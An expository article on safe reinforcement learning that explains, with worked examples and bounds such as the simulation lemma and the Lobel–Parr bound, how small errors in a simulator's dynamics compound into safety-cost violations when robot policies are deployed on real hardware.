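# Compounding errors from simulator-to-real mismatch in safe reinforcement learning

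## What does it mean for a policy to be safe in a simulator but not in reality?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a walking robot should move quickly without falling over or straining its joints. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and destructive, so most of the learning usually happens in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings. The finished controller, called a policy, then runs on the real machine. No simulator is exactly right, so a policy that stayed within its safety limit in simulation can exceed it in reality.

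In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) ran a simulator-trained walking policy on Digit, a two-legged robot. When they commanded it to walk backwards, the real robot became unstable and consistently fell. They then tried to adjust the simulator to reproduce the fall, using recordings from the hardware, but found no adjustment that did. The recordings contained no successful backward walking, so they carried little information about the simulator's errors, and policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way.

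Sometimes the physics missing from a simulator is easy to identify. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025), a policy for a four-legged robot completed a backflip in a simplified simulator that treats the robot as a single rigid body. This model left out the fact that a real robot becomes harder to rotate as it stretches out its legs. The real robot turned too slowly and landed on its back.

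### Why training starts in a simulator

Early in training, a policy acts more or less at random, which can break a robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives this as one reason for training in simulation, along with the large number of samples that the usual algorithms need. As, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPiDR* that simulation also has a safety benefit, because a policy can learn from accidents that would be catastrophic outside the simulator.

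Dao and Fern collected far more experience in simulation than on hardware. They trained walking policies for a smaller, four-legged robot on 1.966 billion steps of experience, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. The policy acts 50 times a second, so a single real robot would have to walk nonstop for about 455 days to collect as much. In each of their hardware experiments on that robot, they recorded 64 four-second runs, or a little over four minutes of data.

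### One decision problem, written twice

A state, s, describes everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds and tilt. An action, a, is what the controller sets at one step, such as a target angle for every joint. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition dynamics, p, give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

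Each step also yields two numbers, a reward that measures progress on the task and a cost that measures harm. For a four-legged robot, As and colleagues set the cost to 1 at any step where a joint goes past 75% of its limit angle, and to 0 otherwise.

A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count: a cost at step t has weight γᵗ. The cost return is the expected discounted sum of costs from the start,

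C(π, p) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and the reward return R(π, p) is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. All the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Dao and Fern use γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. This is not a sharp cut-off, since the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and everything later carries the rest.

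A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines these pieces. The task is to find the policy with the highest reward return among those whose cost return stays at or below a cost limit, d. Write p̂ for the simulator's dynamics and p for the real ones. There are then two problems:

- In the simulator: maximise R(π, p̂) subject to C(π, p̂) ≤ d.
- In reality: maximise R(π, p) subject to C(π, p) ≤ d.

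As and colleagues set up the problem in this way, with the same states, actions, rewards, costs, discount factor and starting conditions on both sides. Only the dynamics differ. Training can work on the simulator's problem alone, whereas safety depends on the constraint in the real one. A policy is safe in the simulator but not in reality when

C(π, p̂) ≤ d < C(π, p).

In experiments by As and colleagues, policies trained with domain randomisation (training across many simulators with different physical parameters) met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on two real machines, a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car.

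### Cost as a weighted average

Nothing inside the policy changes on deployment, and neither does the cost of any given state and action. What changes is how often the policy ends up in the costly ones. The occupancy measure makes this exact. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair under given dynamics:

μ(s, a) = (1−γ) × [ Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ].

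The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Now take the cost return and, instead of adding up costs step by step, group them by state-action pair. Each pair contributes its cost times the total discounted probability of being there, which is μ(s, a)/(1−γ). So

C(π, p) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The cost return is the average cost under the occupancy measure, multiplied by the effective horizon.

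Suppose γ = 0.99, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The cost is 1 in some unsafe region and 0 elsewhere, and the limit on the cost return is 3. In the simulator, the policy spends 2% of its discounted time in the unsafe region, so its cost return is 100 × 0.02 = 2, within the limit. If the real dynamics raise that share to 5%, the cost return is 5 and the policy is unsafe. An increase of three percentage points is enough to break the limit because the effective horizon multiplies it by 100.

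### How far apart two dynamics are

To bound how much the cost can rise, we need to measure how wrong the simulator is. The usual approach is to fix a state and an action, then compare the simulator's probabilities for the next state with the real ones, most often using one of two distances.

Total variation distance is the smallest amount of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the next state is "steady" with probability 0.95 and "stumbling" with probability 0.05 in the simulator, but 0.90 and 0.10 in reality, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

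Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability mass moves. If a foot lands exactly 10 cm ahead in the simulator and 11 cm ahead in reality, all of the probability moves by 1 cm, so the distance is 1 cm.

The foot example also shows why total variation can be a poor fit for robots. The two landing points do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if the real foot landed 30 cm ahead. The Wasserstein distance would grow from 1 cm to 20 cm, which makes it much more informative for simulators with little or no randomness.

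However, a small Wasserstein distance bounds the change in cost only if nearby states lead to similar future costs, which As and colleagues have to assume for their guarantee. This assumption is least plausible near failure, where it matters most. For a robot about to fall, a difference of one centimetre may determine whether it recovers or crashes.

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute from data by sorting both sets of samples, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences. For example, simulated knee angles of 10°, 12° and 14° differ from real ones of 11°, 12° and 17° by 1°, 0° and 3°, an average of about 1.3°. Dao and Fern apply this method to each joint separately, using angles, speeds and actions pooled over whole runs. This tests whether the robot's overall behaviour matches, which is less strict than testing whether each step matches.

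### Gaps in observation, action and reward

A simulator can differ from reality in more than its dynamics. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) divides the mismatch into four parts: observation, action, transition and reward.

An observation gap arises when the policy's inputs differ between the simulator and reality. Simulated sensors often have simple random noise, whereas real sensor noise depends on the state and is correlated over time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives lens distortion and the beam patterns of laser scanners as further examples. An action gap arises when the real machine carries out a command differently than the simulator did, most often because real motors respond late.

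A transition gap exists when the same state and executed action lead to different next states in the simulator and in reality. Floors are a common source of this gap. Soft ground takes a lot of computation to simulate, so policies are often trained on rigid, flat surfaces, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that these policies fail on carpet or grass.

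A reward gap arises when the reward used in training does not capture what people care about, and costs can have the same problem. For example, As and colleagues put a cost on their robot's joint angles, partly because the real robot measures them reliably. One danger is that the robot's legs strike each other, which can happen even when no joint has reached its limit. The joint-angle cost is a sensible stand-in, but a cost of zero does not prove that the legs never touched.

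*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four-way division to agents built on large AI models. For example, a software tool that times out in real use but never did in training counts as a transition gap.

Which category a mismatch falls into depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state includes the motor's internal condition and any commands still on their way to it, motor lag becomes part of the transition dynamics. Dao and Fern do something close to this when they correct motor errors by adding a learned torque inside the simulator. The state can also include observations, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026). A theory that lets only the dynamics differ can therefore cover motor and observation mismatches too. It does not cover a badly chosen cost, which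 better simulated physics would not fix.

### What a safety limit can promise

The CMDP limits expected total cost, which is only one meaning of "safe", and a guarantee of one kind need not imply another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. The main alternatives to limiting the expected total are a limit that applies at every step and a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during a run.

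Mestres and colleagues give an example of the last kind for a walking humanoid robot. Its base must stay at least 0.67 m above the floor, it may lean no more than about 20° sideways or 29° forwards or backwards, and its centre of pressure must stay within the area spanned by its feet. The robot must meet all of these conditions for the whole run with at least a chosen probability.

To see how the limits come apart, take runs of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and no discounting. Here are three imaginary policies:

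| Policy | Expected total cost | Highest probability of being unsafe at any one step | Probability of at least one unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe throughout 1 run in 100, otherwise never | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Unsafe at step 50 of every run | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe at one randomly timed step of every run | 1 | 1% | 100% |

A limit on expected total cost does not distinguish between these three policies. A 1% limit on the probability of an unsafe step, applied at each step, rules out only the policy that fails at step 50. A 1% limit on the probability of any failure during a run allows only the policy that fails in one run out of 100. The strictest limit, which allows no unsafe step in any run, rules out all three.

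*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) uses a coarser scale of soft, probabilistic and hard constraints, and counts approximate solutions to CMDPs as soft. Expected total cost is practical to constrain because it has the same mathematical form as the reward return, so standard algorithms can handle the two together, as Wachi and colleagues note. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of failure but still trained with a cumulative cost, because a single pass-or-fail signal for each run tended to stall learning.

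They could do this because a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of failure. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of failure at or below 1%. The reverse does not hold, since the policy that is unsafe throughout one run in 100 has a failure probability of 1% but an expected number of unsafe steps of 1.

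A limit on expected discounted cost can bound the probability of failure, but discounting weakens that bound because late failures add little to the total. Mestres and colleagues derive how much weaker it becomes. In a 10-second run at 50 steps a second, with γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the end has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start. By their formula, a cost limit designed to keep the probability of failure at 1% then guarantees only that it stays below about 30%. Tightening the limit by a factor of 30 restores the 1% guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

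## How does a small error in the simulated dynamics become a large rise in real cost?

Suppose a legged robot starts from the same posture in the simulator and in reality, but its real foot lands a centimetre further forward than the simulated one. The policy then receives slightly different joint angles and chooses a slightly different action. The changed posture and action lead to another posture that the simulated run never reached. The second step also adds a new error, because the simulator would have slightly mispredicted that landing even from the real posture.

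For a machine without randomness, simple algebra separates the old error from the new. Let f(s) be the real next state when the policy acts in state s, and f̂(s) the simulated one. If the real run is in state s and the simulated run is in state ŝ, then one step later they differ by

f(s) − f̂(ŝ) = [f(s) − f(ŝ)] + [f(ŝ) − f̂(ŝ)].

The first bracket is the existing displacement, carried forward by the real dynamics, and the second is the new error. If the policy's corrections halve any displacement at each step, and each step adds at most 1 mm, the total never exceeds 2 mm. If displacements instead grow from one step to the next, each new error adds to earlier errors that have already grown.

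Small errors in the simulated dynamics tend to grow in legged robots because the robots are unstable. Dao and Fern tied a spring between the foot and hip on one leg of a four-legged robot, which changed the behaviour of a single joint. In four-second trials, the simulator-trained policy drifted by more than 2 m, about as far as a robot walking at 0.5 m/s should travel in that time. The policy failed outright when commanded to walk sideways in one direction.

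Accurate single-step predictions do not prevent errors from compounding. In another experiment, Dao and Fern trained small neural networks to correct one simulator so that it matched a second. One version of the training reset the simulator to the true state after every step, so the networks only had to predict one step ahead. Over longer runs, their corrections increased the mismatch between the simulators, and policies retrained with them performed worse than the original.

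Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found a similar problem with a neural network simulator trained to predict the next state of a two-legged robot. They retrained a walking policy inside this learned model and tested it on a slippery floor in a conventional simulator. The policy succeeded in 93.6% of test runs when the model predicted 100 steps at a time during training, but in only 12.6% when it predicted 1,000. They attribute the drop to accumulated model error, though this may not be the whole cause, since training on wrong predictions can also steer a policy towards them.

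### States the policy seldom met in training

A displaced robot is often in a state that was rare in simulation, and the policy may act badly there. Training raises the reward return and holds down the cost return, both of which are averages under the simulated occupancy measure. These averages weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it, so training does little to correct a bad action in a rare state. The policy, usually a neural network, chooses its action there by extrapolating from states that were common in simulation. A poor action then moves the robot further from those states.

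This change in how often a policy visits each state is called state-distribution shift.

Dai and colleagues trained one policy on floors with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.2, then tested it at 0.25. It slipped and fell in roughly half of the ten-second test segments, because it pushed against the floor too aggressively. In another test, the policy carried a 15 kg load after training with at most 3 kg, and it completed only about 3% of segments. These tests do not show how much of the failure came from the changed physics and how much from poor actions after the first stumble.

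The simulator can be unreliable in the same unfamiliar states because engineers often tune it with recordings of normal operation, which contain few near-falls. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gives the example of a helicopter. A model fitted to data near the desired flight path can be accurate there, but the controller computed from it may steer the helicopter into regions where the model is inaccurate.

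One measure of the mismatch is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. This ratio has no upper limit, because a policy can reach states that the data never covered.

In an extreme case reported by Dai and colleagues, a model trained on recordings of a single policy predicted that a different policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the conventional simulator that stood in for reality. More varied data helped even with the total fixed at 40,000 transitions. Using recordings from 320 policies instead of one raised the normalised return of the retrained policy from 0.15 to 0.90.

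### A worked example: the robot that slips

The smallest useful example has two states, one safe and one unsafe. The robot incurs no cost in the safe state, but at each step there it moves to the unsafe state with probability q. The unsafe state is absorbing, so the robot can never leave it and incurs a cost of 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.99 and the cost limit is 5.

Once the robot has slipped, its remaining cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Write V for the expected cost from the safe state. The robot pays nothing now. At the next step, it is in the unsafe state with probability q and still in the safe state otherwise, so

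V = γ × [100q + (1−q)V], which gives V = 100γq / (1 − γ + γq).

If the simulator has a slip probability of 0.0005, the simulated cost return is 4.72, just within the limit. If the real slip probability is 0.002, the real cost return is 16.53, more than three times the limit.

On any one step, the two probabilities differ by only 0.0015, which is also the total variation distance between the simulated and real next states. But the robot gets a new chance to slip at every step, and nothing reverses an earlier slip:

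| Steps taken | Chance of having slipped, simulator | Chance of having slipped, reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 86.5% |

After 100 steps, the gap is about 13 percentage points, nearly 90 times the gap after one step.

A much smaller error would exceed the limit. A real slip probability of about 0.00053, only 6% higher than the simulated one, brings the cost return to 5.

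The example is simple, but Lobel and Parr (2024) use a similar two-state process, with a small chance of entering an absorbing state at each step, to show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that their upper bound on the error cannot be improved. The example also leaves out the bad actions a policy may take in unfamiliar states. On a real robot, a near-slip could put the policy in a posture it has hardly practised, which would make a full slip more likely.

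### The exact difference in cost

The gap between the real and simulated cost returns has an exact formula, which holds for any policy and any pair of dynamics. It uses the cost-to-go, V(s), which is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. Here V is the real cost-to-go, μ̂ is the occupancy measure in the simulator, and s′ is the next state:

C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) = γ/(1−γ) × E over (s, a) from μ̂ of [ E over s′ from p of V(s′) − E over s′ from p̂ of V(s′) ].

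For each state and action, the bracket is the difference between the real cost-to-go averaged over the real next states and the same quantity averaged over the simulated next states. This is the change in expected future cost caused by simulating that one transition incorrectly. The formula averages this change over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, then multiplies by γ/(1−γ).

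*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) states the result for rewards and calls it the telescoping lemma. Its formula has γ in place of γ/(1−γ) because its occupancy measure adds up to the effective horizon instead of 1. As and colleagues use the version for safety costs. Outside robotics, *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) applies the result to taking patients off devices that support their circulation.

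The proof uses runs in which the first k transitions are simulated and the rest are real. Let Wₖ be the cost return of such a run, so W₀ is the real cost return. As k grows, Wₖ approaches the simulated cost return, because discounting makes the costs after the switch to real transitions negligible.

The runs for Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ both use simulated transitions up to step j, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. At step j, the run for Wⱼ makes a real transition and the run for Wⱼ₊₁ makes a simulated one. Both then follow the real dynamics, so the expected cost after that transition is V(s′). The difference Wⱼ − Wⱼ₊₁ is therefore γʲ⁺¹ times the average of the bracket over the states and actions at step j of the simulated run.

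Adding these differences cancels every intermediate W and leaves the real cost return minus the simulated one. On the other side of the equation, the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on combine the separate steps into the simulated occupancy measure, multiplied by γ/(1−γ).

In the slip example, the unsafe state contributes nothing, because the robot stays there under both dynamics. All of the difference comes from the safe state:

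- The policy spends 95.3% of its discounted time there in simulation.
- The simulator misplaces a probability of 0.0015, treating it as staying safe when it is really slipping.
- The real destination is worse by 100 − 16.53 = 83.47, the gap between the real cost-to-go after a slip and without one.

Since γ/(1−γ) is 99, the formula gives 99 × 0.953 × 0.0015 × 83.47 = 11.81, which matches 16.53 − 4.72.

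The effect of a simulator error on real cost depends on the product of three factors: how often the policy visits the affected state in simulation, how much transition probability the simulator misplaces there, and how much worse the real destination is than the simulated one. Errors compound through the third factor because it depends on the real cost-to-go, which includes all costs after the wrong transition, including those from later errors and from the policy's bad actions in unfamiliar states.

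### The same difference, seen from the real side

A mirrored formula swaps the roles of the simulator and reality. It averages over μ, the real occupancy measure, and uses V̂, the cost-to-go in the simulator:

C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) = γ/(1−γ) × E over (s, a) from μ of [ E over s′ from p of V̂(s′) − E over s′ from p̂ of V̂(s′) ].

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove this version for rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives it by following a real run. At each state, the gap between the real and simulated cost-to-go is the discounted effect of one wrong transition plus the discounted gap at the next real state. Expanding that next gap in the same way, and repeating this at each later state, turns the whole gap into a discounted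 sum of one-step errors along the real run.

In the slip example, in reality the policy spends 83.5% of its discounted time in the safe state, and a slip raises the simulated cost-to-go by 100 − 4.72 = 95.28. The result is again 99 × 0.835 × 0.0015 × 95.28 = 11.81. In this version, the real occupancy measure accounts for the compounding, because earlier slips reduce the time spent in the safe state.

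Both formulas require the real transition probabilities, but they differ in what else one must know:

| Version | Available from the simulator | Must come from reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated occupancy, real cost-to-go | How often the policy visits each state in simulation | The transition probabilities and the future cost from each possible next state |
| Real occupancy, simulated cost-to-go | The future cost from each possible next state in simulation | The transition probabilities and how often the policy visits each state |

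The first version suits a policy that has not yet run on the real machine, because the simulator can show which states the policy visits. But this version depends on the real cost-to-go, which, as Yu and colleagues point out, is unknown. They replace the bracketed term with an upper bound based on the error in the dynamics.

The mirrored version suits a policy that has already produced real data. Each recorded transition gives a sample of the real next state, and the simulator supplies the cost-to-go from there. With enough such data, one could estimate the real cost return directly, but the formula also shows which transitions cause the gap. However, every change to the policy requires new real data. Luo and colleagues avoid this by reusing data from an earlier, similar policy, which adds an error term.

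Combining the simulated occupancy with the simulated cost-to-go gives the wrong answer. In the slip example, it gives 13.48 instead of 11.81, even with the correct real slip probability.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of analysis to policies with a cost limit. The cost computed for such a policy in a learned model doesn't include the effect of the model's errors.

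### When the mismatch is harmless

By the first formula, an error has no effect if the policy never visits the affected state in simulation, or if the real and simulated next states have the same expected future cost. For example, a badly simulated staircase makes no difference if the robot stays on one floor. Similarly, a foot that lands a centimetre off on a wide, flat surface may make no difference to safety.

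Luo and colleagues point out that a model may have to be very precise when the machine is in a critical position but can make larger errors in states that have little effect on the outcome. The average prediction error across all states can therefore be a poor guide to safety.

Some errors make reality safer than the simulator. If the real slip probability were 0.0001 instead of the simulator's 0.0005, the real cost return would be 0.98, below the simulated 4.72, and the bracket in the formula would be negative.

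A simulator that predicts the right cost for one policy may not be safe to use for another, because its positive and negative errors can cancel out under the first policy but not the second. Suppose a simulator makes slipping too likely on grass and not likely enough on tiles. It might predict the right total cost for a robot that walks on both, but too low a cost for one that walks only on tiles.

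Tests on a humanoid robot show that a policy can tolerate one mismatch and fail under another. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* reports that policies trained with domain randomisation walked successfully on uneven, slippery laboratory floors. The experimenters then fitted feet that were 3 kg heavier each and made contact with the ground differently. With these feet, the robot fell on rough terrain under every randomised policy tested. It stayed upright under a policy trained by disturbing the simulated joint torques instead.

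### Why irreversible states and sudden costs are dangerous

The real cost in the slip example is so high because the robot can never recover. Suppose instead a robot in the unsafe state returns to safety with probability 0.1 at each step, so it recovers after ten steps on average. With the same slip probabilities as before, the simulated cost return is 0.45 and the real one is 1.78. The real cost is still about four times the simulated cost, but it is well within the limit of 5.

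The simulator's error is the same with or without recovery, and in both cases the policy spends nearly all its simulated time in the safe state. The main difference is that a slip adds 83.47 to the real future cost without recovery, but only about 9 with it. For a robot, a broken part or a fall it cannot get up from is a slip without recovery, while a stumble is a slip with recovery.

A small error in the simulated probability of a single transition can raise the real cost substantially if the consequence is permanent. In an example by As and colleagues, a policy chooses one action and then stays forever in either a costly state or a cost-free one. The costly state also brings reward, so the policy picks the action more likely to lead there. If that action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in the simulator and 0.52 in reality, and γ = 0.99, the cost return is 50.49 in simulation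 and 51.48 in reality.

If the cost limit is 50.49, the policy is safe in the simulator and unsafe in reality. As and colleagues show that a similar example exists for arbitrarily small errors. A policy that uses its whole cost allowance in simulation will exceed the limit if the real cost is even slightly higher.

A cost function that jumps at a threshold can turn a small error into a large rise in cost, even without an irreversible event. The robot in the earlier example incurs a cost of 1 whenever a joint passes 75% of its limit angle. Suppose a policy holds a joint at 74% in the simulator, but the real joint settles at 76%. The cost return is 0 in the simulator but close to 100 on the real robot, which incurs the full cost at almost every step. If the cost rose linearly with the angle, from 0 at no bend to 1 at the limit, the same error would raise the cost return only from 74 to about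 76.

The dynamics can also cause a sudden jump in cost, even when the cost function itself is smooth. For example, a difference of one centimetre can determine whether a robot recovers or falls. Luo and colleagues assume for one of their results that no such jumps occur, but they call this assumption strong and note that not every real environment satisfies it.

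## How fast can the error grow over time?

The exact formula for the cost gap requires the real transition probabilities, which nobody has before deployment. An engineer often knows only that the simulator's next-state probabilities are never off by more than some amount, but that is enough to bound the rise in cost. Depending on what else the engineer knows about the machine, the error can grow exponentially, quadratically, linearly or hardly at all with the number of steps.

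### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the standard result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They needed it for exploration, to determine how reliable a plan is when it is based on transitions the program has tried only a few times. The same argument works for safety costs.

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and simulated next states. Write V(s) for the real cost-to-go from state s and V̂(s) for the simulated one. The cost at s itself is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

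V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [E over s′ from p of V(s′) − E over s′ from p̂ of V(s′)] + γ × E over s′ from p̂ of [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first bracket compares the same function, V, under two distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving at most δ of the probability. Moving it changes V by at most 1/(1−γ), the gap between a future with no cost and one with full cost at every step. The last term is the gap at the next state. If D is the largest gap from any starting state, then

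D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared because a longer task has more steps at which the simulator can be wrong and also leaves more time for each wrong transition to add cost.

In the slip example, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0015, so the bound is 0.99 × 0.0015 × 100² = 14.85. The true difference, from the exact formula, is 99 × 0.953 × 0.0015 × 83.47 = 11.81. The bound is larger because the lemma replaces 0.953 with 1, as if the policy spent all its time in the badly simulated state, and 83.47 with 100, as if a robot that avoided one slip would never slip later.

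Raising γ to 0.995 doubles the effective horizon to 200 steps. The bound rises about fourfold, to 59.7, and the true difference more than triples, to 38.8.

The lemma also gives a level of simulator accuracy that is enough to guarantee safety. In the slip example, the simulated cost return is 4.72 and the limit is 5, which leaves a margin of 0.28. The lemma guarantees safety if δ is at most 0.28 × 0.01²/0.99, or about 0.00003. This requirement is barely stricter than necessary here, because the policy breaks the limit at an error of about 0.00003.

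Errors in the cost function are much less harmful. If the simulator's cost for each step is off by at most 0.0015, the cost return over 100 steps is off by at most 0.0015 × 100 = 0.15. This bound grows with the number of steps, not its square, because an error in the cost doesn't move the robot. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly separates "response error", which is predicting the wrong outcome for the right states, from "state-displacement error", which comes from being in the wrong states. Only state-displacement error carries over from one step to the next.

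### A bound that cannot exceed the worst possible cost

The simulation lemma gives a bound of 495 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The cost return cannot exceed 100, so this bound is uninformative. At the same γ, the bound exceeds 100 once δ passes about 1%.

Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the recursion, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total exceeds 1. They fix this by tracking the probability that the simulator and the real environment still have in common.

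When the same policy runs from the same start in the simulator and the real world, the overlap between the two state distributions at step t is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of each state's real and simulated probabilities. This overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions. It starts at 1 because both runs have the same start.

From any given state, the two worlds' next-state distributions overlap by at least 1−δ, so at least a fraction 1−δ of the probability the worlds share remains shared after each step. Probability that has already separated may come together again, but that can only increase the overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1−δ)ᵗ, and the total variation distance is at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ.

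Because each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected costs at step t differ by at most that distance. Adding up the discounted differences gives

C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

A little algebra turns the right-hand side into γδ / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)]. This is the classical bound with one of its two factors of 1−γ replaced by the larger 1−γ+γδ. When δ is far below 1−γ, the two bounds nearly agree. As δ grows, the new one levels off below the largest possible cost:

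| γ | δ | Classical bound | Lobel–Parr bound | True difference in the slip example | Largest possible cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0015 | 14.85 | 12.93 | 11.81 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.0015 | 59.7 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 | – | 100 |

This bound is the tightest possible using γ and δ alone. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example, which I restate here in terms of cost instead of reward. A real robot in the costly state stays there forever, so its cost return is 1/(1−γ). In the simulator, the robot moves to a cost-free state with probability δ at each step and never returns, so its cost return is 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)). The difference between the two returns equals the bound.

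The slip example would also reach the bound if the simulated robot never slipped and the real one slipped with probability 0.0015. With slip probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.002, the difference is smaller because some of the simulated robots have already slipped and cannot get worse.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues that because this bound is tight, further progress must come from how engineers fit the simulator, not from sharper analysis of the gap. That is true when only δ is known. Much better bounds are possible with more information about where the errors lie or how the machine responds to a disturbance.

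### Tasks without discounting

Many robot tasks last a fixed number of steps, H, and count every step equally. The overlap argument works in the same way, and Lobel and Parr obtain the bound

H − [1 − (1−δ)ᴴ]/δ.

While δH is small, the distance between the two distributions grows by roughly δ per step. The extra cost is then about δ + 2δ + 3δ and so on, for a total of nearly δH²/2. Once δH is well above 1, the two distributions may have almost nothing in common. Each further step can then add at most 1 to the difference, so the bound approaches the straight line H − 1/δ. For δ = 0.0015, growth shifts from quadratic to linear at around 1/δ, or 667 steps.

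| Steps, H | Classical bound, δH(H−1)/2 | Lobel–Parr bound | True difference in the slip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 749 | 482 | 355 |
| 10,000 | about 75,000 | 9,333 | 1,487 |

In the slip example, the difference stops growing because the simulated robot eventually slips too. The simulated robot slips after 2,000 steps on average and the real one after 500, so the real robot spends at most about 1,500 more steps in the unsafe state.

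Some tasks have no discount or fixed length and end only when the robot reaches a goal. In these tasks, a small error can turn a policy that always reaches the goal into one that never does. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) proves a simulation lemma for such tasks, but the lemma holds only if the model is accurate enough relative to the policy's total cost. It also requires every step to cost at least a fixed positive amount, and the bound loosens as that amount shrinks. A safety cost is usually zero on most steps, so the lemma does not directly cover it.

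### Weighting errors by the states a policy visits

So far δ has been the largest error anywhere, including in states the policy never enters. The exact formula from the previous section averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, so one can bound its bracket separately for each pair. Let δ(s, a) be the total variation error for a particular state and action. The bracket is at most δ(s, a)/(1−γ), by the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma, and therefore

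C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × E over (s, a) from μ̂ of δ(s, a).

Ma and colleagues prove a more general version that allows other ways of measuring the error. It still squares the horizon, but uses an average error instead of the worst one.

Weighting the error by how much time the policy spends in each state can make the bound much smaller. Suppose a simulator misplaces half of the probability in one rare state, where the policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time, and 0.0005 of the probability in every other state. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case error of 0.5 gives a classical bound of 4,950 and a Lobel–Parr bound of 98. The average error is about 0.001, which gives a weighted bound of 9.9.

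The weighted bound never exceeds the classical one, but it can exceed the Lobel–Parr bound when the errors are spread evenly over the states the policy visits. In the slip example, the policy spends 95.3% of its time in the one state with an error, so the weighted bound is 14.15, compared with 12.93 for the Lobel–Parr bound.

As and colleagues bound the bracket using Wasserstein distance instead. If the real cost-to-go changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, and W(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states, then the bracket is at most L × W(s, a). This gives

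C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) ≤ γL/(1−γ) × E over (s, a) from μ̂ of W(s, a).

They then average over all the simulators used in training. Only one factor of 1/(1−γ) appears explicitly, but L can contain a second. If the two states in the slip example are one unit apart, L is the difference between their real costs-to-go, 83.47, and the bound is exactly 11.81. When the robot can recover from a slip, L falls to about 9 and the bound to about 1.3, whereas a total variation bound that assumes the worst future cost would hardly change.

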